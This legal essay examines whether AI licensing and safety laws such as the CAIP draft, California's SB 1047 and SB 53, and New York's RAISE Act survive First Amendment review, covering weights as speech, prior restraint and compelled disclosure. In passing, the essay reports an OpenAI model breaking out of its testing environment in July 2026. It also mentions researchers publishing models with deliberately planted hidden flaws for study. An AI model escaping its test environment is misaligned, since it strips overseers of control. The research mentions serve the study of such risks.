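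Research has somewhat weakened the second premise. In May 2024, Anthropic researchers reported finding millions of patterns inside Claude 3 Sonnet, each corresponding to some idea, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that pattern, the model's responses mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and even identified the model as the bridge. Experts can therefore learn something specific by examining a model's internals, but only if they have access to them.

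Interpretability research, which extracts information from model weights, gives the critics only limited support. It shows that weights are worth studying, but extracting information from an object does not make the object a message. A geologist can learn a river's history from a rock, though nobody made the rock to tell her about it. Weights would look like expression if people published them so that others could read them this way, as some researchers already do when they release a model with a planted flaw for colleagues to find.

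The third premise states the test too strictly. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a parade, the Supreme Court said that expression does not need a narrow, easily stated message. It said the First Amendment unquestionably protects Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and Martin relied on the same passage when he held that source code is protected. The developer of a language model therefore does not lose merely because nobody can summarize a message in its 70 billion weights. The comparison with Pollock is limited, however, because people look at his paintings, while hardly anyone who downloads a model looks at its weights.

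Salib and colleagues also compared weights to machine code (object code) and said that courts do not generally see human expression in such code. That claim conflicts with *Corley*, at least where programmers use the code to communicate with one another. Their comparison fits the Third Circuit's later approach better.

### What developers choose

Training is automatic, but people select the data, write rules about how the model should behave, and rate its answers to guide further training. Sometimes these choices express a clear message. In 2023, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, fine-tuned one of OpenAI's models to give right-wing answers, to show how cheaply somebody could build a politically slanted chatbot. A person who published such a model's weights to make the same point would be in much the same position as Bernstein, who built Snuffle partly to mock the export rules.

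An ordinary frontier model is harder to describe this way. Its developers choose data mainly to make the model good at many tasks. Engineers also make thousands of choices when they design an engine, which Krause used as an example of work with nothing inherently expressive about it. A defender of open weights might answer that selecting training texts resembles editing an anthology, which is certainly expression. But an anthology's readers see what the editor selected, while people who download a model usually have no list of its training texts, and the developer may have worked to keep that list secret.

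These objections suggest focusing, as the Third Circuit does, on what people are doing with the weights when a law stops them, rather than on authorship. Suppose a graduate student trains a small model with a hidden flaw and posts it beside a paper, inviting other researchers to find the flaw. The student is taking part in a scientific exchange and should have little trouble showing an expressive use. A company that posts its best model so that other businesses can build products with it has a much weaker claim, because most of those businesses will load the file without ever examining the weights.

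But researchers will also want to use the company's model, and a rule that stops its release will stop their work too. A researcher could argue that the rule burdens an expressive use, even if that use is a small share of all uses. If a court agreed that the First Amendment covers the researcher's case, the government would have to justify the rule, but the researcher could still lose. The First Amendment covered Corley's case too, and he still had to keep DeCSS off his website.

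Salib and his co-authors are probably right that the weights in a typical frontier release are not protected speech, though their reasoning would deny protection to some publications that deserve it. If a court did find weights expressive, their fallback argument would be sound. They argued that SB 1047 restricted weights because of the dangerous things a model could do, and courts have upheld restrictions on human-readable source code on the same basis.

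### Whose speech is an output?

The text, pictures and commands that a model produces raise separate questions. The developer might claim them as its own speech, and so might the user who requested them. Even if they are nobody's speech, listeners might still have a right to receive them.

Salib and colleagues rejected the claim that a language model's outputs are its developer's speech. A narrative video game conveys what its makers want to convey, but a company builds a language model to produce nearly any statement, including ones that nobody at the company knows or believes to be true. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, or state that Paul was the best Beatle even if all of OpenAI's staff disagree. Developers often insist that such answers are not the company's views, which makes it awkward for them to claim the answers as their speech in court.

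The claim is stronger for a developer's general policies. A company that trains its chatbot to avoid insults, or to present several sides of a political dispute, has made a choice about expression even if it did not foresee the chatbot's exact words. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives this argument some support. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social-media companies could remove or rank posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, much as an editor does.

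*Moody* is an uncertain guide to AI, though. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws applied to, and it did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett was unsure whether any human makes a constitutionally protected choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide what is hateful. A chatbot's individual answers are often even further from a human decision.

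Users have a simpler claim. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a newspaper, approves the draft and sends it has spoken, just as a politician speaks when she reads a speechwriter's words. Salib and his co-authors accept that the chatbot is then a tool for expression, and say that such tools get some protection, though less than speech itself. That protection can still be substantial. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though paper and ink are tools for speech rather than speech itself.

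A user who asks an AI model about rootworms is seeking information, not conveying a message as a letter writer does, so the user's right to speak offers little protection for the model's answer.

### The rights of listeners

A chatbot has no more constitutional rights than a foreign government, but Americans who want to read its answers have a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court based its decision on the law's effect on the American addressees, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any rights.

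In their 2023 article *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson were inclined to think that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, partly through the rights of the companies that create the models, but mainly through users' rights to listen and to speak. Their approach explains why courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government, as even Salib and his co-authors agreed they should. If no human's speech were at stake, it would be hard to justify that result except by pointing to the people who would have read the criticism.

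The two camps disagree mostly about how strong the right is. Salib and colleagues thought courts would apply a fairly lenient test to a safety rule that affected listeners. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson expected outputs to be protected much like other speech, with its familiar exceptions. The difference hardly matters for a ban on political answers, which should fail under either approach. It matters more for medical advice or chemistry instructions, where there may be good reasons both for the government to intervene and for listeners to ask.

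A federal trial court in Florida considered these arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she faulted the company for not explaining why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

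The judge left open the possibility that fuller evidence would change her mind, and her ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Some AI outputs have no human audience. In 2000, the Second Circuit considered a program that issued signals to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had urged customers to follow the signals mechanically, and the court held that a signal used this way was not protected speech, even though it consisted of words. The same reasoning would apply to AI agents, which issue commands to other software. When a model books a flight or breaks into a server, it may produce text at every step, but nobody has to read it. A government could restrict those actions without interfering with anybody's right to receive ideas.

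### The recipe problem

Salib and colleagues treated SB 1047 as a rule about what models do. That is plainly correct for a model that attacks a power grid on its own, and *Corley* is a good precedent for that case. It is less clearly correct for the bill's best-known example, a model that explains how to make a biological weapon. That model supplies text, and harm follows only if a person reads, understands and acts on it.

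The Second Circuit allowed the government to suppress DeCSS because the program worked without anybody understanding it, and it contrasted such code with instructions that depend on a human reader, such as a recipe. Dangerous instructions written by a model also depend on a human reader, so a critic can argue that a rule against models that produce them targets the content of their output. The government usually needs a much stronger reason to restrict content than to restrict what a program does. This seems a better argument against SB 1047 than the claim that weights are code, but critics gave it much less attention.

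Salib and his co-authors wrote that courts have long permitted restrictions on some very dangerous speech, such as speech integral to a crime or material help to foreign terrorists. Those exceptions would cover a chatbot's operator who knowingly helped a terrorist group. They apply less clearly to a developer, because they usually depend on what the speaker knew or intended, and a developer ordinarily has no particular criminal in mind.

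The rule's defenders also argue that SB 1047 applied to a system that could answer a novice's questions one after another, correct mistakes and adapt a plan for making a weapon to the equipment available, which a book cannot do. The bill did not forbid anyone to publish instructions for making a weapon, and its final version excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A judge might accept that interactive assistance is more a service than a publication. No court has yet ruled on the question, which will become more pressing as models get better at teaching.

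### What each kind of rule restricts

A bill can restrict research papers, source code, weights or hosted access (use of a model on the developer's own servers). The speech claim differs for each, so a court would look at which of them a license covered.

| What the rule restricts | What courts have decided | What remains open | Example from the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Scientific writing is speech | Whether an extreme danger could justify stopping a paper on AI | Gladstone AI's suggestion of blocking papers on efficient training |
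| Source code | It can be expression, and government can regulate its function | Whether the publisher must first prove an expressive use, as the Third Circuit requires | None of the four permits in the CAIP draft |
| Weights | None of the leading code cases deals with them | Whether publishing them is expression, and for whom | CAIP's weights permit; SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk |
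| Hosted access | One trial judge let a company raise its users' right to receive speech | Whether outputs are speech, and whose | CAIP's deployment permit; the same ban in SB 1047 |

A developer would need a training permit before any of these forms of communication takes place. The speech claim is weakest at this stage because the developer has published nothing and the model has produced no output for users. Several appeals courts have protected people who film the police in public, reasoning that nobody can show a video without first recording it. A developer could still make the same argument about training a model it intended to publish, but it would also have to persuade the court that publishing the model would be expression.

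A company that offers only hosted access keeps its weights secret, so it cannot argue that it has a right to publish them. It has to base its case on its outputs and its customers' rights. The export-control order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public, shows how such a case might look. Anthropic could have argued that the order cut it off from foreign readers, which Fletcher in 1999 had considered an obvious burden on a speaker's rights. But it would first have had to establish that Fable 5's answers were its speech. Its American customers could have sued as listeners instead. Customers who used the model to read about politics would have had a stronger claim than those who used it to run their accounting software.

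## Would a licence to train or release a model be an unlawful prior restraint?

If publishing model weights is sometimes speech, the CAIP draft's permit for weights was probably unconstitutional as written, while SB 1047's final rule on releasing models probably was not. The draft would have made developers wait for approval from officials who could judge them by their reputation, whereas SB 1047 didn't require approval. Both conclusions are uncertain because the closest precedents concern newspapers, films and newspaper vending machines.

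### Why courts distrust prior approval

American courts treat a prior restraint as more dangerous than a later penalty for the same words because it prevents the public from judging the government's decision. If a court punishes a publisher afterwards, people have already seen the work and can judge whether the punishment was fair, but if officials stop the work in advance, nobody outside the government can tell what the public has missed.

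The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and a prosecutor used it against the *Saturday Press*, an antisemitic weekly that accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4. In a passage that Mark and Scher quote, it described preventing prior restraints as the "chief purpose" of the constitutional guarantee. It also allowed for exceptions, such as blocking publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

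Forty years later, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. It lost 6–3. Mark and Scher take their test from this case, which requires the government to show that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Those words come from a concurring opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only one other justice joined. The Court's own very short opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. In a 1976 case about press coverage of a murder trial, the chief justice again demanded near certainty of harm. CECC's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, an overview from a congressional commission, explains that he would not rule out that a government might one day show it.

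A federal trial judge thought the government had met the test in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren stopped the article because wrongly blocking it would infringe a cherished right, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to protect. About six months later a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

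Supporters of AI licensing tend to reason as Warren did. Mowshowitz, for instance, thought wrongly approving a model was a worse mistake than wrongly refusing one. Judges applying the First Amendment usually presume the opposite, accepting some harmful publications to avoid suppressing harmless ones.

Warren's decision is also a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. A statute specifically restricted nuclear-weapon designs, and test explosions had shown what the weapons could do. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration for AI. They found "no clear precedent" that speculative risks, even existential ones, justify a prior restraint. The government can now also cite the OpenAI model that broke out of its testing environment in July 2026, but that is still much weaker evidence of danger than a bomb test.

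A ban on publishing AI research, such as the one Gladstone AI suggested exploring, would face this demanding test. Mark and Scher class a licence to release models differently, as an administrative prior restraint, which courts sometimes allow if the licensing process has enough safeguards.

### What a licensing system needs

The safeguards come from a dispute over a film. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but prosecuted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction. It did not forbid states to license films, but it set conditions:

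1. The censor has to prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue a licence or go to court to stop the film.
3. Any restraint before the court rules must be as brief as possible and do no more than keep things as they are.
4. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Justice William Brennan explained that "the censor's business is to censor", so a censor may care less about free expression than a judge does. Maryland's experience supported him, since the state's highest court had reversed the censors in every reported case. In the only case with a reported timetable, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final victory. Many exhibitors would show another film rather than wait that long.

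Maryland rewrote its law to meet the conditions and kept licensing films until 1981, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*. The other states that still censored films stopped within two years. Requiring a licence to publish is therefore not automatically unconstitutional, though few governments have thought it worthwhile under these rules.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Court held by 4–3 that Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, had given its mayor too much discretion over which newspapers could put vending machines on the pavement. He had to give reasons for refusing a permit, but he could attach any terms to one that he thought "necessary and reasonable".

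Brennan, again writing for the majority, saw two dangers. A newspaper that depended on street sales might endorse the mayor, or stop criticizing him, to keep its permit. And if the mayor punished a critic, that would be hard to prove, because the ordinance set no standard for judging his decision. Quick court review would not solve this, since the judge would have no standard either. The newspaper could therefore challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit.

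Brennan limited this rule to licences with a close connection to expression or to conduct commonly associated with it. He gave building permits as an example of a licence that is rarely useful for censorship, even though a newspaper may need one for a new printing plant. Much of the constitutional argument about AI permits concerns whether they are more like permits for newspaper machines or building permits.

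### The weights permit, step by step

Under the CAIP draft, a panel of three judges has 60 days to decide whether to give a company a permit to publish the weights of a high-concern model. If a court treats the publication as speech, it may find that too long. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days was too long for Chicago's officials to review a film before going to court. A court might still accept 60 days, because a model takes longer to test than a film takes to watch and the *Freedman* decision allowed for differences between media. But the draft also anticipates missed deadlines, and Mowshowitz's account mentions no remedy for the applicant. If there is none, the agency could in effect refuse a permit by not deciding.

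If the panel refuses an application, the company can appeal to a board and then sue, but Mowshowitz describes no deadline for either stage, and the company cannot publish in the meantime. The Court found the same fault in Maryland's law, under which a film stayed banned until the exhibitor had won in court, however long that took. Delay could hurt an AI company even more than a film exhibitor, because a model that leads its field when the company applies may be mediocre by the time a judge rules.

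The draft also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to earn a high enough score. Under the original *Freedman* rule, the agency would have to go to court and prove that it could lawfully stop the release. That rule may now be less strict. In a 1990 case about licences for sex-related businesses in Dallas, three justices wrote that the city did not have to sue first, partly because the owners had a strong incentive to sue. An AI company that has spent $100 million on a model has the same incentive, but a university laboratory has less of one. The three justices still required a prompt decision and prompt access to a court, so delay is a more reliable objection to the draft than the burden of proof.

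The score could also depend on the applicant's reputation, the sort of standard the Court rejected in Lakewood. The Court was particularly concerned that newspapers had to reapply every year, because the mayor could then punish them for what they had already printed. Under the draft, each new set of weights needed a new permit, so a developer would almost always have another application to make. A chief executive who wanted to criticize the president would have to consider how doing so might affect the company's score.

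The draft did not require the agency to define reputation narrowly. It did require the agency to publish scoring rules, and a defender could argue that, under the *Lakewood* decision, those binding rules would supply the standards that the statute lacked. But a company could have challenged the law before the agency wrote its rules, and without applying for a permit.

The last problem is the clause that sets a special standard for reviewing stricter rules. If the agency tightened a scoring criterion until no open-weight model could pass, a company would need clear and convincing evidence to overturn the change. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), which Brennan relied on in *Freedman*, California required veterans to prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government to get a tax exemption. The Supreme Court held that the state had to carry the burden of proof when it penalized speech.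 A judge would probably apply that principle despite the clause, so the clause would not defeat a good free-speech claim, but it would make it harder for the government to argue that the courts provided an effective check.

The drafters could have fixed most of these problems with a page of changes. They could have set deadlines for the board and the courts, required the agency to issue the permit or sue when time ran out, limited the consideration of reputation to safety violations, and removed the special standard. Developers would still have needed prior approval, but the permit requirement would have had a much better chance in court.

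### Licences aimed at what a model does

The government would say that film censorship is the wrong comparison, because the permit concerns what a model can do and not any message its weights convey. If a court agreed, it would use a more lenient test. A rule that restricts speech because of its content has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. A rule with some other purpose faces intermediate scrutiny. Salib and colleagues give the test in the Supreme Court's words:

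- The rule has to further "an important or substantial governmental interest".
- That interest must be "unrelated to the suppression of free expression".
- The burden on speech must be "no greater than is essential".

The last condition does not require the government to choose the method that restricts speech least. Mark and Scher list several cases in which courts upheld rules on software under this test. In one from 2008, an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions argued that code is speech, and the judge let the prosecution continue.

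A content-neutral licence also does not need most of the safeguards required for film censorship. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in public parks. The city did not have to go to court each time it refused a permit, because the rule governed the use of park space, not the content of speech. But the Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and allow judges to review their decisions. The CAIP draft would therefore be easier to defend on delay and the burden of proof if a court saw it as a rule about dangerous functions, but its reputation factor would remain a problem.

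A court might not see the whole draft that way. Mark and Scher expect rules against help with biological weapons to involve filtering text by subject, which a judge could call a restriction on content. They also note that safety training can accidentally shift a model's political answers, so a critic could argue that compulsory safety tests censor the model. An accidental shift would usually count as a side effect of a valid rule, unlike a permit condition requiring a chatbot to avoid a political subject.

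Mark and Scher think a well-written safety rule could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were planning an attack. The ruling helps a government whose evidence is mostly predictions. But the Court stressed that Americans could still speak independently about those groups, and the ban covered only help given to them or coordinated with them. A developer that posts weights publicly has not coordinated with anyone, so the case supports licensing open release less than Mark and Scher suggest.

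### The Lawfare argument and TikTok

In June 2024, Salib and colleagues applied intermediate scrutiny to the version of SB 1047 that the state Senate had passed in May. They thought the bill easily met the first condition, an important government interest, because the Supreme Court had accepted much smaller interests, such as keeping television broadcasts available and preventing petty crime. They thought it met the other conditions because it targeted hazardous capabilities and left developers free to release models that lacked them.

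They accepted that the rule might keep a model off the market for a long time. If testers could get the model to design a bioweapon, and nobody knew how to prevent it, the developer might have to shelve the model until safety research improved. They compared this to a ban on fires during a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. The result would be different if California rejected safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set standards nobody could meet.

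The comparison to a fire ban works if most releases, like most fires, carry no message, but it works less well for a researcher whose scientific point depends on other people examining the weights. A protester who cannot burn an effigy can still wave a placard, but a researcher who publishes a paper without the weights gives nobody a way to check the result. The fire ban is also temporary, ending when it rains. For research releases, whether the rule restricts more speech than necessary seems a closer question than Salib and colleagues allowed.

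Seven months later, in a decision that helps their side, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that would ban the video app unless it was separated from Chinese control. SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland* records a 9–0 vote, one week after the argument. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and it chose intermediate scrutiny, as the law firm Dorsey explains. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, the justices considered the law content-neutral because Congress was worried about China's access to the data of 170 million American users, not about what they posted. The appeals court had also upheld the law under heightened scrutiny, as the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* notes.

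The Court deferred to the judgement of Congress and the executive that China might misuse the data, though the government had not proved that China had done so. This is the part of the decision most relevant to AI, because a government defending an AI licence would also have to rely on predictions of harm.

But the justices emphasized that their decision was narrow, and the threat came from a foreign adversary, which an American developer is not. They also did not have to decide whether the government could act to stop China from manipulating what users saw, a purpose much closer to censorship. The law did not let officials decide which Americans could publish, so the Court had no reason to consider the safeguards for licensing. The decision would have helped CAIP show that its purpose was important, but it would not have fixed the problem with the reputation factor. It would probably help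 California less, because courts defer to the federal government on national security and have little reason to defer to a state.

### SB 1047's final text

The final version of SB 1047 was not a prior restraint, at least in the technical sense, although the Chamber of Progress called the bill one. Developers would not have needed anyone's approval, and the state would normally have sued only after a release. Most laws that restrict speech, including libel law, also impose penalties afterwards.

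The one exception is that the attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction to stop a release in advance. If weights are speech, that order would be a prior restraint. But the state would have had to start the case and persuade the judge, as the *Freedman* decision requires. The remaining question would be how quickly the judge ruled.

The final text also does fairly well under intermediate scrutiny. Preventing mass casualties or $500 million of damage is an important interest. The bill defined critical harms by their consequences, and its exclusion for readily available information suggests that its purpose was not to suppress ideas. Its cost thresholds meant that it burdened relatively few speakers, and the companies it covered could still publish papers and source code.

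California would have had more trouble with evidence. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a government has to show that the harm is real and not merely conjectural, and a judge in 2024 might have wanted more than forecasts. The clause on other harms of "comparable severity" would also have been hard to defend as narrow, though a court could have struck it and kept the rest.

The way officials used the bill could have made it a prior restraint. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as a system of censorship, although the commission had no power to ban anything. If California's attorney general had privately warned developers not to release certain models, the developers could have cited this case.

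Federal officials may already have created such a problem. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA For AI"* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the government's voluntary testing of frontier models "a licensing system in disguise". His main example was the export-control order against Anthropic, which the company got lifted through private talks, with no public standard or appeal. He also opposes formal licensing, but thought it would at least come with published reasons and limits set by Congress. The Center for American Progress likewise argued that a programme is voluntary "in name only" if the government punishes companies that decline. The *Bantam Books* precedent would help a developer only if the model or its outputs counted as speech.

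### Training, possessing, publishing and selling access

Courts could treat the CAIP draft's separate permits differently. The training permit most resembles a building permit, because it comes before anything is published. A developer probably could not challenge the permit system as a whole on free-speech grounds, even if it planned to publish the model. It could still sue if officials refused its own permit because of its political views, since the government may not use even an ordinary licence to punish speech.

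A permit to possess weights is harder to classify. It is a security rule when it applies to a company that keeps its own weights secret. But the draft also required a permit for anyone who wanted a copy of somebody else's high-concern weights, which made it a licence to read as well as to publish. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home, even though it could ban their sale. If weights are speech, a researcher who wants to study a copy on her own machine may have a better claim than a company that wants to sell one.

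The rules for licensing speech apply most naturally to publishing weights, because that has the closest connection to expression. A company that sells access to a model has to argue from the model's outputs and its customers' rights instead. The draft strengthened that argument because its deployment permit covered a specific set of users, so an official would have decided who could receive the model's answers. SB 1047 had no comparable rule.

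### Was the draft "abjectly unconstitutional"?

When CAIP published its draft, Will Duffield, also of Cato, called it an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz accused such critics of crying wolf. He wanted someone to distinguish between bills that would clearly fail in court, bills that were legally doubtful, and bills that were legal but would not work, ideally with probabilities. He conceded that the critics often point to real problems.

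Duffield was right to call the permit to publish weights a "prior restraint", as even Mark and Scher's analysis confirms. He was wrong to call it "unprecedented", since Maryland licensed films for decades and the federal government licensed the export of encryption software. His word "abjectly" is too strong, because the drafters could have repaired the bill's worst defects and its fate depended on an unsettled question about weights. So Mowshowitz's complaint about exaggeration is fair here. But Mowshowitz did not test Duffield's claim against the case law, and the reputation provision, which made him most uncomfortable, is the one a court would be most likely to reject.

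The table attempts the graded answer that Mowshowitz asked for, with rough levels of confidence instead of probabilities.

| Rule | Better-supported result | Confidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP training permit | Valid | Fairly high | Officials might use it against a company for its views |
| CAIP weights permit, for a company's own secret weights | Valid | Fairly high | The reputation factor |
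| CAIP weights permit, for publishing | Invalid as written, if weights are speech | Fairly high on that assumption | Most frontier weights may not be speech |
| CAIP deployment permit | Invalid in part | Low | How strongly courts protect people's right to receive AI outputs |
| SB 1047, release of weights | Valid | Moderate | Evidence that the risk is real |
| SB 1047, hosted models that explain how to make weapons | Valid | Low to moderate | A court might call it a rule about content and apply strict scrutiny |

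A court that agreed with Duffield about publishing could have barred the agency from enforcing the draft's weights permit against people who publish or study models, while leaving the hardware and training permits in force. The agency could then still have stopped a company from training a dangerous model, but it could not have used the weights permit to stop anyone from posting one that already existed.

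## How did later laws and bills answer the objection?

The state laws that followed SB 1047 dropped most of what critics had called authoritarian, but there is little evidence that the free-speech objection was the main reason. California and New York now require large developers to publish their safety plans. Opponents of such laws have argued that forced publication can also violate the First Amendment. Montana gave its residents a right to use computing power, while senators from both parties kept proposing that federal officials evaluate models before release.

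### What California dropped

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill on frontier models, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), these developers have to:

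- publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes their risk assessments and the results
- send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger

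A smaller company that trains a frontier model also has to report incidents, but its release report covers only basic facts such as the model's intended uses. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. A developer can publish its report on the day of the release, and no official has to read it first. The state does enforce the developer's own promises. If a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that can help a novice make a bioweapon, releasing one would break the law. The developer could change the framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

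This arrangement answers the objection that officials would decide what is safe, because each developer writes its own standard. But it also rewards developers for promising very little. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with the law by publishing a "barebones framework" written in general terms.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would have banned deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047's central rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to closely follow the law California had enacted, and the rewritten act drops the ban.

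| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Statement of compliance to officials | Every year | No | No | No |
| Full shutdown | Yes | No | No | No |
| Customer identification by cloud companies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
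| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | 10 percent of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The shutdown rule disappeared in two steps. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, and stressed that they would not have to maintain that ability. By September the committee's list of required disclosures no longer included the one about shutdown.

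### Did the objection cause the change?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. The working group he convened after the veto published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 began that year as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and Wiener added the transparency requirements in July. The committee described the bill as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations.

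Lobbying explains many of the later changes. The September analysis lists those made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also took away the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. A state department will instead recommend changes in the definition to the legislature.

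The committee did not give free speech as a reason for any of these changes, but a few of them help speakers. A developer cannot be penalized for a false statement about its risks if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, as SB 1047's final text did.

The registered opponents of SB 53 were again business groups. One of them, the Chamber of Progress, had called SB 1047 a prior restraint. It opposed SB 53 even though the new bill did not restrain any release, so prior restraint was evidently not its only reason for opposing regulation.

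Hochul's stated reason was to give New York and California a common standard. That explains why New York dropped the ban in RAISE, but not why California's law has no such ban.

The civil-liberties campaign may still have had an indirect effect, because it helped make SB 1047 controversial and so easier to veto. Civil libertarians and business groups also shared some aims, such as preventing the attorney general from acting alone to widen the law. Nobody can fully separate these influences, but the better-supported account is that the veto set the direction of later legislation, the working group supplied the replacement, and industry narrowed it.

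Illinois has since passed a law that goes beyond publication and requires outside audits, a requirement California had removed. Bullock doubts that the audits will be rigorous, because developers will choose and pay the auditors.

### From banned publication to compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that makes a company publish a risk report therefore raises a constitutional question even if the company may release any model it likes. The answer depends largely on which of three tests a court applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

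- **Strict scrutiny** is the starting point when a law dictates what somebody must say. The government usually loses.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** is a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** applies to some compelled commercial disclosures. They must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

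Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses, but that changed after 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices at crisis pregnancy centres. The Court held that abortion was anything but an "uncontroversial" topic. Companies have since argued that other required disclosures are controversial too. The Ninth Circuit has rejected cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger, but it upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones.

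In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, the Ninth Circuit gave this argument an important victory in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It blocked a California law that made social-media companies report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024), a commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, welcomed the ruling. The decision made transparency laws harder to defend shortly before California's legislators turned to them for AI.

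In another 2024 case, the same court blocked a California law that made online businesses report on the risk that children would see harmful content. It reasoned that the law required businesses to give opinions about that risk and to reduce the risk. The ruling is an awkward precedent for SB 53, which also requires companies to assess a risk and describe what they are doing about it.

### The test case

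The leading AI case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend enforcement while the case continues.

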